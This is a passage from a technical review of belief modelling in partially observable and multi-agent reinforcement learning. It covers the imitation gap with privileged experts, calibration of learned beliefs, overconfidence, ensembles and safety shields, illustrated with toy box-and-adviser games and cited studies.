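If the adviser always guessed, the first gap would be 67 points and the last would be zero. If it always told the truth and the answer stayed visible, both gaps would be zero. In either case, even a perfect belief would add nothing useful to the current observation.

The gaps have these meanings only if training works about equally well for every policy. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can fail. In simulated robot tasks, recurrent networks with some features hidden often did better than memoryless networks that received every feature. All five policies should therefore use similar networks, and the one with the true state should do best. The recurrent network should also learn to predict the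 same labels as the belief model.

In a team, the first gap combines the loss from what nobody knows with the loss from what only a teammate knows. A sixth policy that receives everyone's history can separate the two. In the rescuers' problem with a penalty of −2, a pair that knew the victim's location would score 10, a planner who saw both signals would average 6.0, and two rescuers acting separately average 5.36. The unreliable signals therefore account for 4.0 of the total loss of 4.64, and the lack of communication accounts for only 0.64. Researchers also need to keep the teammates' policies fixed while they measure an agent's belief.

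Published studies include different parts of this comparison:

| Study | Policies compared |
|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | true state, perfect memory, raw history, current observation |
| Sokota and colleagues | search with the exact belief and with learned beliefs |
| Wang, Dong and colleagues | true state, learned belief, ordinary MAPPO |
| Yang and colleagues | learned belief, ordinary MAPPO, MAPPO with joint observations |
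| Pritz and Leung | learned belief, raw history |
| Tessera and colleagues | raw history, current observation |
| Ellis and colleagues | raw history, time step only |

None of them includes all five. Tao and colleagues, who study single agents, come closest. In their version of Battleship, the policy with perfect memory receives a grid of all its past hits and misses. The grid contains everything useful in the history, but the policy still has to work out where the ships are likely to be.

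The exact belief is the hardest condition to provide. Nobody can calculate it for a StarCraft battle, but calculating it is practical in smaller tasks. In HoneyComb, where Belief-I2Q failed, there are only 15 possible pairs of better corners for an uninformed agent. If the informed agents' policies were fixed and known, a computer could update the probability of each pair after every move.

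## What a belief is worth when the state cannot be predicted

A belief that leaves the hidden state uncertain can still improve an agent's decisions, because the best action often depends on how uncertain the agent is. In the three-box game, small changes to the rules determine whether a belief helps, adds nothing or does harm.

### Asking, and declining to guess

Suppose the adviser always tells the truth and charges 0.2. An agent that doesn't know where the reward is can ask, open the named box and earn 0.8, compared with an average of $\frac13$ for opening a box at random. The decodability error is $\frac23$ before the answer and zero after it. Before the answer, the flat belief implies that asking is better than guessing at any charge below $\frac23$. Afterwards, the agent uses the belief to remember the answer.

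In a variant of this task, there is no adviser, and a safe exit gives a reward of 0.5 and ends the episode. The agent can't find out where the reward is, and a better network wouldn't help. A calibrated belief gives each box a probability of $\frac13$, so the expected reward from opening one is $\frac13$ and the agent takes the exit. An agent that draws one guess from the same calibrated belief and treats it as the truth discards those probabilities. It expects a reward of 1 from the box it guessed, so it opens that box instead of taking the exit and averages $\frac13$.

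An agent trained on reward alone could also learn to always take the exit. A belief helps only when the best choice depends on the history. Suppose that in half of all episodes the agent receives one free answer from the unreliable adviser. If it opens the named box after an answer and otherwise takes the exit, it averages 0.58. Always taking the exit and always opening a box both average 0.50. The agent is never sure where the reward is, but it gains by knowing when it is less uncertain.

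### A belief that never changes

If an agent's history gives no information about the hidden state, the exact belief is the same after every history. It stays at $\frac13$ for each box when there is no adviser, and at 70 per cent heads for a biased coin that nobody sees. A constant input can't help a policy tell one situation from another, so a policy without a belief model can do as well as one with it. It can learn from reward to bet on heads, or to take any exit with a visible reward above $\frac13$.

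A learned belief may even be a drawback here. A network trained on limited data can output slightly different probabilities after different histories, and the policy may respond to these differences even though they carry no information about the state. Knowing the odds in advance could reduce training somewhat, but engineers can supply those odds as one fixed set of numbers.

In a team, the history must also carry no useful information about what teammates know. In the Tiger game described earlier, player 2 could never predict the tiger's location, but a growl revealed what player 1 would do.

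### A confident model that is wrong

If the exit is still available and a network assigns 0.9 to a box chosen at random and 0.05 to each of the other two, opening the favoured box seems to be worth 0.9, so the agent refuses the exit. It wins a third of the time and loses about 0.17 on average. The agent that trusted a single guess behaved the same way and had the same average reward, but it needed a better rule for using its belief, whereas this one needs a better model.

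The loss depends on the agent's decision as well as on the network's error. A network that assigned 0.45 to a random box would also be wrong, but the agent would still take the exit and lose nothing. Underconfidence can also cause a loss. If the network assigned 0.45 instead of $\frac23$ to the named box after one answer from the unreliable adviser, the agent would take the exit, again losing 0.17.

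As in the earlier search example, overconfidence can also stop an agent from asking questions. With a truthful adviser that charges 0.2, the agent with this network opens a random box immediately and loses 0.47.

### Two agents that share the same doubt

Two agents must now open the same box, and they score 1 only if it holds the reward. Both have the exact belief and no advice. If they agreed beforehand to open box 1, they succeed a third of the time. If each samples a box from its own belief, both choose the right one with probability $\frac13 \cdot \frac13 = \frac19$.

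When $n$ agents hold the same exact belief $b$ and each samples from it separately, they succeed with probability $\sum_s b(s)^{n+1}$. With a shared rule, they can succeed with probability $\max_s b(s)$. If both agents hear the unreliable adviser name box 1, these probabilities are 0.31 and 0.67. The beliefs are already exact, so better beliefs can't close this gap.

GlobeDiff has this problem in principle, because each agent acts on a state generated from its own random noise. Yang and colleagues trained the policy on true states, which were the same for every agent, so training never included agents acting on different assumptions about the state. These disagreements may matter little in a StarCraft battle, where much of the state is visible, but win rates don't measure how often they occurred.

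With a shared random seed, agents with the same network and input would generate the same state, which would raise their success with the boxes from $\frac19$ to $\frac13$. GlobeDiff's agents had the same input in the tests with joint observations. Agents with separate histories could still generate different states from the same noise.

This is less of a problem for a policy that receives a summary of many samples, as in Believer and Belief-I2Q. Two agents with the same belief receive nearly the same summary, so they can learn a convention such as "open box 1 when in doubt". If each agent instead opened the box that appeared most often in its own samples, they would again succeed only one time in nine under a flat belief, because the most frequent box would be random for each agent.

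### Why a fully informed expert teaches guessing

An expert that sees the true state has no reason to ask for advice, or to take an exit worth 0.5 when it can collect 1. Engineers often train agents to imitate such an expert all the same, because imitation gives the agent a target at every step. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what the student learns. If training visits states in the proportions of the exact belief, the policy that minimises the usual imitation loss is

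$$\pi_{\text{IL}}(a \mid h) = \sum_s b(s)\, \pi^S(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi^S$ is the expert's policy. This is the same as running the expert's policy on a state sampled from the exact belief, so with the boxes a perfect student guesses, and averages $\frac13$ where 0.8 or 0.5 was possible. Two such students succeed together one time in nine.

In their Poisoned Doors task, imitating the expert is worse than doing nothing. One door has a reward of 1 behind a fixed code, which the agent must learn by trial and error. One of the other doors, chosen afresh in each episode, has a reward of 2, and the rest have a penalty of 2. The expert always opens the door with the reward of 2. With four doors, a student that imitates the expert averages −0.67, although opening the coded door would earn 1 every time. In the experiments, imitation scored −0.59 and reinforcement learning scored 0. The best combination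 of the two scored −0.17, and a new method called ADVISOR scored 1.

ADVISOR trains a second network only to imitate the expert. Where this network matches the expert, the student imitates the expert as well, and elsewhere it learns mainly from reward. The weight on imitation is $e^{-\alpha D}$, where $D$ is the divergence between the expert and the second network. A large divergence may mean that the student's history lacks the expert's information, or only that the second network hasn't learned yet, so $D$ too mixes irreducible uncertainty with estimation error.

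The method also helped in a team task in which agents with a limited view had to spread out over landmarks. Its final score was −405.6, compared with −416.7 for imitation and −456.0 for reinforcement learning. It wasn't best on every measure. In a search for household objects, it succeeded 29.9 per cent of the time, compared with 31.6 per cent for reinforcement learning.

Another of their examples shows how imitation fails to teach searching. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, 10 steps from either end. The goal is at one end, and the agent can see only one step ahead. A sensible agent walks to one end and turns back if the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The expert always walks straight to the goal, so until its student sees an end, the student goes left or right with equal probability at each step. It takes 81 steps on average to see an end this way, and 91 to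 reach the goal. In a two-dimensional version, students did nearly as well as possible when the expert could see exactly as far as they could, and much worse when it could see slightly further.

Language models have the same difficulty. In *Look Before You LEAP* (2026), the teacher already has a close-up of the relevant part of an image, while the student has to request one. Because the teacher never makes that request, reweighting its answers cannot teach the student to make it. In the paper's simplified model, answering without looking gives a reward of at most $\frac12$, while inspecting first, with a penalty of $c$, gives $1 - c$. Similarly, a teacher that rarely declines to answer produces a student that answers even when it can't see enough.

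A student may learn nothing from a teacher that always succeeds. In an example from *PAST* (2026), a student writes $T$ random bits and succeeds if they are all the same. The teacher looks up the student's last bit and recommends it at every position, so the teacher always succeeds when it writes the answer itself. At each position, the student has only its earlier bits, which are independent of the last one. The recommendation therefore looks like a fair coin toss to the student, which already tosses a fair coin and so learns nothing. With ten bits, it succeeds one time in 512. The task requires only consistency, not hidden information, much as the two agents at the boxes needed to agree.

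One remedy is to use an expert that has no more information than the student, though such experts are harder to obtain. In a maze from *IGDrivSim* (2024), students of a fully informed expert never learned to explore, while students of an expert with the same information as them quickly learned the best policy. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) instead combines the expert's demonstrations with a prior assumption about the penalty for exploring, so that the agent can weigh exploring against copying the expert.

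Robots can also learn to search if the privileged information goes to the critic instead of a teacher. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a policy to copy recorded actions, weighting each by $e^{A(s, m, a)/\beta}$. The advantage $A$ measures how much better an action is than the average for state $s$ and memory $m$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the weights favour good actions. The recordings don't have to come from an informed expert, so they can include searching, which gets a high weight if it leads to success. In one task, a policy trained to imitate an informed expert went straight to the centre because the expert never scanned the scene. The policy trained with the new method learned to scan and succeeded nearly 100 per cent of the time.

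### Walking robots with noisy motors

Imitation is safer when the observations reveal most of the state and the agent has no information to gather. Song and colleagues studied this case in simulation, with a two-legged walker that had to run, and a humanoid and a dog that had to walk. The expert received the true state, including the speed of each joint, and the student received the last three camera images.

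The student imitated the expert by either behaviour cloning or DAgger. In behaviour cloning, it learned from recordings of the expert. In DAgger, the student also acted for itself, and the expert showed what it would have done in each situation. The alternative to imitation was reinforcement learning from the same images. Without motor noise, DAgger had the best final performance in all three tasks and took less computing time than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning was competitive for the walker but not for the humanoid or the dog.

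Song and colleagues then added random noise to every action, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Reinforcement learning generally did better relative to DAgger as the noise increased, and it was ahead at the higher levels. Giving the student two, three or four images made no clear difference to DAgger. Reinforcement learning sometimes improved with more images, but it took longer to train. They present these results as curves from five runs per setting.

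The pattern fits their theory of the perturbed Block MDP, in which random transitions can leave uncertainty that a longer history doesn't remove. This uncertainty harms a student that imitates a state-based expert, while a student that learns from reward can look for actions that work reasonably well in all the likely states.

Two further tests support this explanation less clearly. In one, networks learned to predict the state from one to five images, without motor noise. The angular velocities of the limbs were hardest to predict. The error was 0.82 for the angular velocity of the left ankle and only 0.006 for the angle of the left elbow, on a scale where always predicting the average would score about 1. Errors were largest at the start of an episode, when the network had every image since the episode began, so part of the early error probably reflected real ambiguity. But the networks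 didn't receive past actions, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that limited data or imperfect training could also have contributed.

In the other test, they compared the beliefs of networks that read two to five images with those of a network that read ten. The differences shrank slightly as the number of images increased, and motor noise hardly affected them. The differences were largest for the dog, although reinforcement learning came closest to the best possible performance there. The noise experiments therefore show when each method did better, but they don't show that a rise in irreducible uncertainty was the reason.

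A student whose motor noise was 0.2 did better imitating experts trained with more noise than an expert trained at its own noise level, clearly so for the humanoid and modestly for the dog. An expert with noisy motors has to choose actions that still work if they go slightly wrong. Such actions may also suit nearby states, so confusing two similar states may do the student less harm. The advantage disappeared when the student's motors had no noise. All the noise was artificial, and Song and colleagues didn't test tasks that require gathering information.

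### How learned uncertainty goes wrong

Overconfidence is the most clearly measured failure. In theory, a network trained with the logarithmic loss learns the exact belief, because the same history occurs with different states. But in a large problem, almost every history occurs only once, so the network can lower its training loss by memorising the state that occurred with it and assigning that state a probability near 1.

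van Niekerk, Heck and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing What You Know*, studied this in systems that help people to find restaurants or book trains. The hidden state is what the user wants, such as a cuisine, an area and a price range. The most accurate systems of the time identified the whole goal in just over 55 per cent of turns and were fully confident in the rest of their answers too. Systems that kept a belief were also overconfident, and got the whole goal right in only about 47 per cent of turns.

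A model can also fail by learning to ignore its latent variable, as Pritz and Leung's decoder seems to have done when it spread one wide bell curve over three treasures. Wang and colleagues got a better result when they retrained Believer to describe the state with two numbers and plotted its samples. The samples formed a separate cluster for each box after advice and covered all three boxes without it. Neither set of plots measures whether the clusters had the right probabilities.

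Errors can also build up when an agent calculates each belief from the last one. Suppose the agent sees that a switch is on, and the switch never moves, but its model assumes a 1 per cent chance of a change at each step. With no further observations, the agent's belief that the switch is on falls from 100 to 68 per cent after 50 steps. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) proves when such growth stops. If each update adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ and shrinks the existing error by a factor $\alpha < 1$ on average, the expected total never exceeds

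$$\epsilon + \alpha\epsilon + \alpha^2\epsilon + \dots = \frac{\epsilon}{1 - \alpha}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the limit is 0.1. The agent's belief about the switch also levels off, but only at 50 per cent, when it contains no information from what the agent saw.

Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker results of learned belief search in StarCraft to accumulated error, but other causes could produce the same win rates. Song and colleagues measured a related effect in actions rather than beliefs by varying episode length from 50 to 450 steps and scaling the total reward to the same range each time. The reward lost through imitation grew strongly with episode length for behaviour cloning and less for DAgger, which lets the student practise recovering from its own mistakes.

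The best measurements for unfamiliar histories come from Sokota and colleagues, who found that a belief model in Hanabi became less accurate when the players changed their policies. A belief that is accurate in training doesn't prevent this. In the noisy label-guessing test described earlier, *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* also trained a version of the network to match the exact belief's mean and variance. When the noise was stronger than in training, this version did no better than the simple one.

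### Testing whether a belief is calibrated

To test calibration, researchers group predictions by their stated probability and check how often each group is right, often plotting the results as a reliability diagram. For a continuous state, they can instead calculate how much of the belief's probability lies below the true value. If the belief is calibrated, a tenth of the true values should fall in its lowest tenth, and so on. *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* used such a test and found its model's beliefs well calibrated. It also compared them with the true distributions of the hidden state, a stricter test.

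Most tests of language models' confidence have covered single answers. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) points out that keeping a calibrated belief about a hidden environment over many steps is a separate problem. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) tested this with agents that attach labels such as "probable" or "doubtful" to their claims about the environment. Another language model judged which claims were true. The labels were underconfident but improved during training.

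Part of that underconfidence may come from the scale, which treats "unknown" as a probability of about zero. An agent that correctly marks a claim as unknown therefore looks underconfident whenever the claim is true. *Agent-BRACE* argues that underconfidence is the safer error, because a hesitant agent keeps gathering evidence. This holds when evidence is easy to get and mistakes are permanent, but at the boxes an underconfident agent could take an exit it should have refused, or pay for advice it didn't need.

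A team can't test its beliefs on old data alone, because new policies can change what a history means. The convention gap in Hanabi tested calibration on actual play and found that a belief based only on the literal rules greatly overestimated how often people's plays would fail.

### Ensembles and smoother targets

van Niekerk, Heck and colleagues compared several ways to correct overconfidence about the user's goal:

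| Training | Whole goal correct | Correct values all in top three | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary loss | 46.8% | 70.0% | 1.996 |
| ordinary loss, temperature scaling | 46.8% | 70.0% | 4.758 |
| ordinary loss, dropout ensemble | 47.2% | 71.1% | 2.909 |
| label smoothing | 46.3% | 74.6% | 1.292 |
| label smoothing, dropout ensemble | 46.4% | 76.1% | 2.217 |
| label smoothing, ten separate models | 48.4% | 84.1% | 0.841 |

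The calibration error can't exceed 1 under the printed formula, so the figures must be on another scale and only comparisons between them are meaningful. Temperature scaling, which softens every prediction by the same amount, made calibration worse. A dropout ensemble averages several predictions from one network, each made with different random parts switched off. Van Niekerk and colleagues write that this improved calibration, but their table shows that the error rose.

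Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 for the true answer with a lower value. With three boxes and their smoothing setting, the targets are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. This counteracts memorisation, but it also distorts the output of a network that would otherwise learn the exact belief. With the standard form of the loss and unlimited data, the network would output 0.62 instead of 0.67 after one answer from the unreliable adviser, and 0.9 instead of 1 after an answer from a truthful one.

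Ten models trained on different samples of the conversations gave the best result. An ensemble can also indicate where its uncertainty comes from. van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking and the Effects on Dialogue Policy*, use the decomposition

$$\underbrace{H\Big(\tfrac1M \sum_m q_m\Big)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\tfrac1M \sum_m H(q_m)}_{\text{data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I}_{\text{knowledge uncertainty}},$$

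where $q_1, \dots, q_M$ are the models' beliefs and $I$ measures how much they disagree. Data uncertainty is an estimate of irreducible uncertainty, and knowledge uncertainty is a warning of estimation error. For three models and no advice about the boxes, the values in bits are:

| What the three models output | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\frac13$ for every box | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
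| 0.9 for a different box each | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 for the same box | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the middle row, every model is wrong but their average is the exact belief, so the agent takes the exit. In the last row, the models all make the same mistake, so the ensemble looks certain and the agent refuses the exit.

van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues compressed an ensemble into a single network that still reports both kinds of uncertainty, and gave these measures to the policy that decides what to say next. The policy performed better and was more robust with both simulated and human users. This is direct evidence that better estimates of uncertainty about a hidden state can improve decisions, although the hidden state is one user's goal and there is only one learning agent.

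### Retraining and caution

An ensemble wouldn't have solved the problem in HoneyComb, because every model trained on random play would have learned the same probabilities, $\frac13$ for each corner, and their agreement would have suggested that nothing was wrong. A team in this situation needs belief models trained on its current behaviour.

Sokota and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that retraining works. They compared the same search with and without fine-tuning the belief model, and fine-tuning improved both the beliefs and the scores. Believer and GlobeDiff also retrain their belief models as behaviour changes, but their main comparisons don't isolate the effect of retraining. All three need either true states or a simulator, which agents in decentralised training usually lack.

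A policy can also be designed to tolerate errors in its belief. A safety shield blocks actions that could lead to disaster. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes a shield that uses the set of possible states but ignores their probabilities. Overconfidence makes this shield unsafe only if the belief rules out the true state. But the shield also can't use evidence that makes a state unlikely without ruling it out. If opening an empty box were a disaster, the shield would still block opening any box after the unreliable adviser had named the same one ten times.

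*How to Explore with Belief* (2024) directly tested how well agents tolerate errors in their beliefs. The agents learn to explore an environment whose state they can't see, and the researchers added random noise to the exact beliefs, with a variance of up to 0.04 per entry. With small errors, the agents did almost as well as with exact beliefs. An objective with a term to regularise the belief was significantly more robust than one without it. Independent noise is a mild test because it doesn't push every belief in the same direction, whereas overconfidence does.

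Neither the ensemble studies nor the noise test involved several learning agents. In a team, each agent would also have to be able to predict how cautious the others will be. If two agents must open the same box or leave together, and only one doubts its belief enough to leave, both may do worse than if both had made the same mistake.
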